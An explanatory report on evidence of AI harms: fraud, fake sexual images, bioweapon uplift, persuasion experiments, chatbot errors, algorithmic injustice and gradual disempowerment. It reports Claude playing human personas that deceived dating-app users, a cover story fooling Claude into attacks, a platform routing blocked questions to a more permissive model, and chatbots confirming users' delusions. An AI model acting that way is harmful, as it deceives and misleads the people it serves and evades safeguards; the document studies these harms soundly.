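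A case from Anthropic's September report better shows what AI changes. A Chinese app studio used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them, while advertising the service as entirely human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep the conversation going. To allay suspicion, the studio also hired real people to make video calls, roughly one for every three AI characters. Anthropic doesn't say how much money the users lost. Many users probably never found out that they had been talking to software, so they will not appear in any count of AI-related complaints.

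### Sexual images made without consent

Making a convincing fake sexual image used to take time and some skill with editing software, but now an ordinary photograph and a short request can be enough. Many people who make these images today could not or would not have made them by hand, whereas in fraud AI speeds up what criminals were already doing. Uplift therefore probably accounts for a much larger part of the harm from fake sexual images than of the harm from fraud.

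Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in revealing clothing or nearly naked. Grok posted the results publicly, often below the original photograph. Apps that undress people in pictures already existed, but Grok made the images free and effortless to produce and showed them to the victim's own followers.

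The British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations in January, while Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, then announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It could impose these limits on every user because it ran Grok on its own servers.

The Grok images were also easier to count because they were posted publicly. Researchers can take a sample of public posts, find what share is sexual, and use that to estimate the total. This method counts images rather than victims, and researchers often can't tell from an image whether the person in it consented. They also can't sample images from apps whose users keep them private or send them only to a few classmates.

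Official crime figures don't fill this gap. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion (threats to publish intimate pictures of the victim) in 2025, but it doesn't say how many of the pictures were fake. It lists 1,764 AI-related complaints of extortion of every kind, 763 of harassment or stalking, and 214 involving crimes against children. None of these categories covers only sexual images. Financial losses are even less informative, because the $1.4 million lost by victims of AI-related harassment and stalking doesn't measure their humiliation and fear. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the harm from such images is well documented but that, as with voice-cloning fraud, systematic data are scarce.

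### Biological weapons

Counting past cases is of little use for estimating the risk from biological weapons, because a successful attack would be very rare and very destructive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI doubled the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That would add 100 expected deaths a year, even though most centuries would have no attack.

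Researchers therefore use human uplift trials, in which participants answer written questions or do harmless laboratory work. OpenAI published an early written trial of GPT-4 in 2024, with biologists and students as participants. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher than those with only the internet, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

That result is only mildly reassuring. A trial with too few participants can miss a modest effect, and someone who writes a good answer may not be able to carry out the work in a laboratory. Above all, the result applies to GPT-4, which today's models have far surpassed, and the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had not run such trials on their flagship models.

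Developers rely mostly on tests of the model alone. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the point where they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. It has added stronger filters as a precaution. Headlines about AI and bioweapons often confuse being unable to rule out a danger with having demonstrated it.

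Anthropic has also described five cases of biologists using Claude in countries where it does not offer its service, on work that could lead to medicines or to weapons. It doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and it doesn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. In one case, Anthropic's filters limited a bird flu researcher to its weakest models, which mainly helped with data analysis, planning and editing. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research projects linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most of the projects were ordinary civilian science.

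One of the five cases illustrates how little a single company's refusal may achieve. An online platform was selling virologists hidden access to Claude. When Claude's filters started blocking the virologists' questions, the platform's developers had another company's more permissive model answer them. Claude then provided close to zero uplift on those questions, but the virologists could still get help from AI.

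### Few cases, from companies with something to sell?

A sceptic can point out that the numbers so far are small. The 2025 espionage campaign produced a handful of confirmed break-ins, and 98% of complaints to the FBI don't mention AI. Much of the other evidence comes from Anthropic, which, like OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, may gain from making its models sound powerful. It may also gain politically. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats Mythos Preview as proof "beyond doubt" that AI models now matter to national strategy. He uses the dangers of such models to argue for compulsory outside tests and for government power to block releases, and Anthropic intends to spend substantial money supporting its own legislative proposal.

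This is a good reason to be careful with claims that only Anthropic can check, such as the 80 to 90% estimate or the identity of the hackers. It is a weaker reason to doubt the overall picture, because AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, the NCSC hears from organisations under attack, and the FBI's figures come from victims. Anthropic's reports also contain much that is embarrassing for the company. A simple cover story fooled Claude into attacking companies, and on the dating apps Claude stayed in character even when users told it about a serious illness. Other developers may have commercial reasons not to disclose such failures, so their silence is poor evidence that nobody misuses their models.

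Under-reporting also weakens the argument from small numbers. AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, thinks the FBI's totals are probably only a fraction of the true losses because so many fraud victims never report it. The gaps are especially clear for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The FBI lists 16 AI-related ransomware complaints with total losses of $0. It explains that some victims report no amount, and that its figures normally leave out lost business and repair costs. The true figures are almost certainly higher than the official ones, but nobody knows by how much.

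Defenders use the same models as attackers, which is the strongest reason to expect less harm than the attackers' abilities suggest. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was about to give about 150 more organisations access. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that developers had fixed over a thousand flaws in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that officials point to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation.

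Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements are compatible, since those attacks used weaknesses that were already known. Together they suggest that an organisation that installs every update promptly may end up safer than before AI, while one that leaves known flaws open for months faces attackers who now find them faster and at less cost. Horne still thinks Britain may see an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

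## Does AI-made misinformation change what people believe?

False content does harm only at the end of a series of steps: someone makes it, someone spreads it, people see it, some of them believe it, and some of those act on it. AI has made the first step much cheaper, but fake articles have no effect if nobody reads them. As with crime, the harm AI adds is the difference from what would have happened without it, and that difference varies from step to step.

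The source of the falsehood matters too. A propagandist who makes false content on purpose still has to find an audience. When a chatbot gives someone the wrong election date, nobody meant to deceive, but the error already has an audience in the person who asked.

### The sceptical case

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, is among those who expect AI to help propagandists a great deal. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), she says people can now run an information operation very cheaply, at a quality that was impossible in 2016.

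Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, think fears about AI-made misinformation are exaggerated because demand and distribution limit misinformation more than supply does. Long before chatbots, the internet held more false stories than anyone could read. A fairly small group of people, who look for claims that fit what they already believe, consume most of them, and producing more stories doesn't enlarge that group. Better fakes don't help much either, since a real photograph with a false caption is often convincing enough. To reach people, a propagandist still needs followers, an advertising budget or a platform that promotes the post.

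This argument is strongest for fake articles and pictures. AI could matter more where it takes over a later step in the chain. For example, a chatbot can argue with each person individually, and a search engine can show an AI-written answer above all the links.

### What happens when a chatbot argues about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults through a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the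 two groups' average final ratings, in points.

The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after the conversation, participants still showed 36 to 42% of the original effect.

Giving the models personal information about each participant, which many people worry will make AI more persuasive, added less than half a point on average. Telling them to argue with facts and evidence helped much more, making them 27% more persuasive than when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with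 a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist can therefore get a persuasive chatbot without using a frontier company's model or facing its safeguards.

The researchers also had an AI system check 466,769 of the models' claims, and compared some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to supply many facts eventually runs out of accurate ones.

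Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective features would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made fewer than six checkable claims per conversation, and 16% of them, or about one, were inaccurate.

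The falsehoods don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it did not become significantly more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also added no persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The experiment shows that AI can change political opinions and that it spreads falsehoods while doing so, but not that false claims work better than true ones.

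*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., Nature, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions of political candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). According to Science News, Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. About a third of the effect remained a month later. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), people moved about 10 points towards the candidate they had liked less. Americans may have been harder to move because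 most had already made up their minds.

Lin's team told the chatbots to stick to facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in every country and with every model, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This agrees with the Hackenburg team's finding on tailoring but not on conversation. Hackenburg's study is the better guide on conversation because it was much larger and so better able to detect a moderate difference.

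*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. Even an AI only as persuasive as a volunteer would add something to a campaign, because a campaign can run far more chatbots than it can recruit volunteers.

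### From a paid conversation to a campaign

The chatbots' effects look large compared with those of political advertising, which probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. But an experiment removes most of the obstacles that a campaign faces. Participants are paid for their attention, hear nobody argue for the other side, and report their opinions straight after the conversation. Participants in Lin's study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). That may have made them more resistant, but it also means everyone who took part had agreed to listen.

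Hackenburg and colleagues think attention may be the most important limit. Their participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. However, they had already set time aside for a study, and someone scrolling through their phone may give a political chatbot much less time.

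The effect of chatbots on an election depends heavily on how many people use them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If every one of those chatbots had secretly promoted the same candidate and shifted its user by 3 points, the average shift across all adults would be 0.24 points. If a third of that shift lasted a month, 0.08 points would remain. The shift could still matter in a close race if it were concentrated among undecided voters.

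Science News reports that the chatbots in the American experiment seldom changed how people planned to vote. Participants felt a little warmer towards the candidate they opposed but still preferred their own.

AI could also be more persuasive in real life than these experiments suggest. People talk to the same chatbot for months, and they may not notice persuasion when they have asked about something else. Researchers have not yet measured how this affects elections.

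### The 2026 US midterms

Deck (2026) reports that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Some of the ads were closer to caricature than to forgery, such as one that showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, under a slogan calling him a Clinton lover. But according to Xinhua, much of the AI content was not labeled as AI-made, so viewers could mistake an invented scene for a real one.

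The $187 million fits the sceptical argument well because campaigns spent it on showing the ads to voters, which is still expensive even though making a fake video has become cheap. Campaigns would have spent much of that money on ordinary ads anyway, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as additional persuasion.

About 90% of the AI ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates opponents faked most often, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, adds that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

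These results rule out the idea that AI ads decide elections by themselves. The ads may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them. The results also provide little evidence about persuasive chatbots, which, unlike ads, can answer a person's objections.

### Errors in ordinary answers

Chatbots can also mislead people who aren't looking for false stories. The argument about limited demand is weakest here, because people who ask a factual question want a true answer.

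The best-known study of such errors comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

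Only 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy, though people often quote the 45% figure as the share that were false. The most common fault was sourcing, at 31%, for example when the cited page did not support the claim. The EBU also found fewer significant problems in answers to simple questions. Excluding sourcing, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

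The study has two weaknesses. The journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for an audience, and they told the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The products have also changed since, and were already improving at the time. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier BBC test published in February 2025.

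Newer tests give very different figures because the researchers asked different questions and counted different faults. Forum AI looked for any factual error in answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Kevin Greene of Princeton University, whose work Bode and Groome summarise, asked only when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examines how chatbots respond to misleading claims about elections.

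| Test | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | Significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| EBU, 2025 | Significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | At least one factual error about elections | Nearly 36% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | Not clearly debunking foreign propaganda | About 25% |
| Greene, 2026 | Inaccurate answer about how to vote | About 5–8% |
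| ISD, 2026 | Affirming a misleading election claim | 4% at most |

Chatbots seem to be fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods and worse at getting every detail right. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* supports this. The British fact-checking charity asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions, but some presented outdated rules as current or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. Such errors can matter more than a false belief about a politician, because someone who follows an outdated rule may miss a benefit or lose the chance to vote, even if their political opinions stay the same.

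A wrong answer also does more harm if nobody checks it. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links. The links may also not be the best ones. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting and found that they directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

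But without chatbots, people would use search engines, which can also mislead them. In NPR's test, a search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. This happened more often than chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood at all. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot to check a suspicious story may therefore be better informed. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, although Google's did much better than Microsoft Bing's. Google objected that people rarely ask questions like these.

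AI search summaries also reach more people. In a survey that Xinhua cites, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, while about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary, many of them probably without asking for one.

### Invented reporters and networks of fake accounts

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped an Iranian operation that was using ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names. According to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026), the operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. AI helped with distribution as well as production, because the articles were good enough for real outlets to publish to their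 own readers. How many people read the stories, and whether any changed their minds, is unknown.

Networks of fake social media accounts existed before chatbots, but people had to write the posts, and copied phrases often exposed the accounts. AI can give each account its own personality and let it reply to whoever answers. The dating apps that Anthropic investigated had over 4,700 invented characters, so it is possible to keep thousands of them in conversation. Campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

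The larger danger is still a forecast. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in Science in 2026 of "swarms" of AI accounts that coordinate, learn from people's reactions and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. This is plausible because people take cues from what others seem to think. But platforms can remove such accounts, and a swarm won't persuade people if its accounts mostly interact with each other. There is good evidence that people can build these networks, but very little on how much they change opinion.

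Propagandists can also target chatbots instead of people. If a chatbot searches the web before it answers, a website with almost no human readers can still influence its answers. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned media more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a falsehood. This is a gap in the sceptical argument, because false articles can influence chatbots even if nobody wants to read them. Such articles haven't overwhelmed the chatbots so far. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods, and Wack also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve their answers.

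American campaigners have started competing for the same influence by legal means. The left-wing group Run for Something has built a service that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change those answers, and a conservative organisation studies which sources the models cite.

### When real evidence looks fake

Convincing fakes also help people deny things that are true. Once everyone knows that AI can fabricate a recording, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake, which the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for instance, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. This tactic can work even if the liar never makes or spreads any AI content.

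Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gains by calling a true story false, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal and then read a made-up response from the politician. Support for the politician was higher when the response called the story false than when it did not. This effect appeared mainly when participants had read about the scandal, and the denial largely failed when they had seen a video of it. The researchers ran these experiments before AI could easily make convincing video, so denying video evidence may work better today.

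Whether fakes are making people distrust everything is much less certain. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts fear this, but their fear does not show that it is happening. Schiff and colleagues found that the politicians' denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

People who doubt a recording may ask a chatbot whether it is real. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made the material themselves.

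## In what ways does AI take power away from people?

People can lose power to AI by letting it judge for them, such as when they ask a chatbot whether a recording is genuine. This is voluntary and may be sensible. People can also lose power when an authority uses software to make decisions about them that they have no real chance to contest. Finally, AI can concentrate power, because a government or company that can use machines has less reason to listen to the people who used to do the work.

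The evidence is stronger for some kinds of disempowerment than for others. Researchers have counted conversations in which users let AI make judgments for them. A parliamentary inquiry and a regulator have examined a case of unfair decisions in the Netherlands. The claim that AI will concentrate power is still mostly a forecast.

### Letting a chatbot decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of how users hand over their judgment to AI. It covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how humanity as a whole could lose power.

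The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, losing a skill is not enough to make someone disempowered, so a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS does not qualify.

A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as help with programming, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Suppose a user with vague symptoms fears a rare disease. The rating would be "none" if Claude pointed out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggested seeing a doctor, but "severe"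 if it simply confirmed the user's diagnosis.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only Claude on moral questions | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to Claude | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

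These rates are rough. The researchers found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. It counts a "severe" from the model as agreeing with a "moderate" from a person.

The problem is concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions to wait three to four hours before sending. When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too strongly with what they already thought, and seldom by making things up. In the worst cases, it confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were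 persecuting them.

Anthropic stresses that users actively ask for this and usually accept the answer without much resistance, so one could object that nobody has lost any power. An adult who lets a friend write a difficult message has made a free choice, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. But some users plainly regretted it. About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had written. Some later told Claude that "it wasn't me". In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and most of them never expressed doubt. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, and someone who regrets a message may not come back to tell the chatbot.

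The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this is due to AI. People also hear from friends and internet forums that their former partner is a narcissist. Some experimental evidence suggests that chatbots have an effect of their own. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people became less willing to repair a real conflict after talking to a model that flattered them.

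In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average where users had evidently acted against their own values, but people who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. This matters because developers use human ratings to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to pick helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that using it to choose answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. So standard training doesn't solve the problem, though it may not make it worse.

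The share of disempowering conversations in the rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within individual topics. The reason is unclear. One possibility is that as models make fewer simple mistakes, people rate fewer conversations to report them, so disempowering conversations make up a larger share of the sample.

If a billion people each had one chatbot conversation a week, and Claude's rate applied to all of them, about 760,000 conversations a week would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Fewer people would be affected, since someone with a delusion may come back every day. Other chatbots could have higher or lower rates. One that people use mainly for company could do considerably worse than Claude, whose users do a lot of programming. The risk to a typical user is small, but even a tenth of 760,000 would be a lot of patients for a health service that has to care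 for people in a crisis.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A parent who receives a demand from the tax office cannot opt out of it the way a user can close a chatbot. The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Until 2019, the tax authority applied an "all or nothing" rule, under which a parent who made a mistake could lose the entire allowance. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of it, the authority would reclaim the full €10,000. The law had no hardship clause, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry into the scandal.

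Politicians were demanding a tougher line on fraud, especially after the press reported that Bulgarian families had claimed benefits without living in the Netherlands. A summary by the University of Antwerp puts the loss from this fraud at about €10 million. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a model, trained on past cases, that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

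The Dutch data protection authority tested the model with pairs of invented applicants who differed only in nationality, and the non-Dutch applicants got higher risk scores. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After they suspected about a hundred parents of Ghanaian origin in connection with one childcare institution, they decided to investigate all 6,047 parents of Ghanaian origin in the country. The University of Antwerp argues that such decisions then became part of the model's training data.

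Accounts differ on what happened after a high score. According to the University of Antwerp, the authority stopped payments without any official checking the result. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the model was a first filter, and officials then examined the riskiest claims and hastily marked some as fraudulent. In both accounts, people did little to correct the model. Officials who expect fraud because the computer has flagged it may be a poor safeguard, even if they formally make the decision.

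The authority then demanded the money back, on average €27,500 to €30,000. Parents it accused of malice or gross negligence could not pay in instalments. It also pursued whole groups under what officials called the "80/20" approach, accepting the risk of catching honest parents along with fraudsters. When parents went to court, judges usually upheld the rule. The highest administrative court did not begin to consider whether a repayment was proportionate until 2019 (Verfassungsblog, 2021).

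The National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but the government regarded this as an isolated case. In 2020 further reports showed that the problem was much wider. By the time the government resigned in January 2021, the estimated number of parents affected had reached 35,000. The government had to create a compensation fund of €500 million, fifty times the estimated loss from the Bulgarian fraud.

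The algorithm was only partly responsible for ruining families in the affair, although people often cite it as the cause. The inquiry blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts, but the use of nationality in risk profiles was outside its remit. The algorithm affected who was investigated, while the law and the officials who applied it determined how much families had to repay for a mistake. Choosing families by lottery would have been less discriminatory, but those chosen would have faced the same ruinous demands. If the authority had kept the algorithm and asked only for the money that parents could not account for, foreign families would still have faced unfair suspicion, but far fewer people would have lost their homes. Automation probably made matters worse by letting the authority find many more small errors than its staff could have found by hand.

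Parents were powerless because they could not get a fair hearing, which is a problem with any automated decision, however simple the software. No one had lost control of an AI system. The model was far simpler than today's chatbots, and the authority could have switched it off at any time.

The Venice Commission (2021), which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, called the failings serious and systemic but found that the rule of law had worked in the end. It did, but it took years, and many families had already been ruined by then. AI might help people defend themselves sooner. Amodei proposes that anyone facing government action should have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own AI. Such advice could have helped Dutch parents find errors in their files, but it could not have won many cases before 2019, because the judges accepted the rule.

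Reform has been slow. In July 2024, Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* reported the data protection authority's view that "very little has changed". DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that a few months later the authority found that the student grants agency had also used a discriminatory algorithm to look for abuse. Other European countries also score people for fraud, but The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* notes that they have had no comparable official investigations. The Dutch case may therefore be no worse than the others, only better documented.

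### When rulers need fewer people

In August 2013, staff at the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules. Their superiors did not change course, but the warning later helped the inquiry establish what the ministry had known. Officials can also leak documents or refuse orders, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and workers can strike. Rulers and employers have to take this into account as long as they need these people.

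AI could make rulers less dependent on the people who carry out their orders. Amodei gives the example of a fully automated army of drones, which could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He also warns that AI could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from data that companies already sell. A secret police force used to need thousands of people to read letters and follow suspects, and some of them might have revealed what it was doing. An AI system could do much of that work with a small staff directing it.

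Companies could gain the same kind of power over their workers. A strike works because the employer loses money while nobody is working. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI, and the studios needed them to write scripts. If AI could write the scripts just as well, a strike would only save the studios wages. Amodei suggests that the state may eventually have to support many people's incomes, for instance through a universal basic income. This could prevent poverty, but it would not restore the leverage people had when they could strike, and they would depend on whoever paid them.

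Most of this has not happened. Amodei says that the drone army sounds like science fiction today, and he presents lasting mass unemployment as a serious possibility rather than a certainty. But the AI industry is already concentrated. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes leading AI research as controlled by seven large American technology companies and a handful of others. That gives a few executives great influence over the technology, though not yet over the population. Amodei is one of those executives, and he warns that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

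The need for human cooperation has never been a very reliable check either. Many armies have fired on civilians when told to, and Dutch officials applied the repayment rule for years. An AI system that refused unlawful orders every time could be safer than a frightened conscript. Amodei wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, possibly with an off switch controlled by judges or a legal review panel, and wants to ban the weapons' use inside the United States. Whether that would work depends on who trains the systems and who can change them later, because a government that controlled both could train its drones to treat all its orders as lawful.

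### Losing power without a rebellion

So far, somebody always gains the power that others lose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that humanity as a whole could lose influence over its own institutions without any AI system rebelling and without any person planning it. They also presented the argument at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It is the most developed account of what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, and it runs roughly as follows:

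1. The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, ideas need people to spread them, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI will become able to fill these roles better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and states to let it, even if some of their leaders see the danger.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have fewer ways to put pressure on institutions.
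5. Losses in one area will make it harder to resist in the others. For example, people without economic power will find it harder to influence politics, and a culture made by AI may persuade them that this is fine.
6. The loss could become permanent and, because people need food, land and energy that AI systems could use for other purposes, might even end in extinction.

The first step is true today, and the second and third have begun. AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei, and several developers have weakened their pledges to pause, partly because of their competitors. The remaining steps are forecasts, which present harms can illustrate but not confirm. The Dutch state, for instance, depended on its citizens' taxes and votes throughout the scandal and still treated many of them terribly.

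That example also shows a weakness in the first step. Institutions may need the population in general without needing any particular minority, so dependence is only one source of protection. Laws, habits and moral beliefs also protect people, and they may last after the dependence ends. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison because their governments need less tax from citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

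The researcher Tom Davidson raises the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that humans still own the companies and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to these owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems receive wages, governments can tax those wages heavily and give the money to people.

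This is a good answer to the claim that all humans will lose economic power, but most people could still lose theirs. In a country where 10% of the people own everything and 90% live on their wages, humans would still receive the whole national income once AI did all the work, but the 90% would receive nothing unless the state gave it to them. Davidson acknowledges this and expects a strong concentration of wealth. Defenders of the original argument add that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Someone who lives entirely on investments or benefits cannot recover from losing them the way a worker can recover from losing savings.

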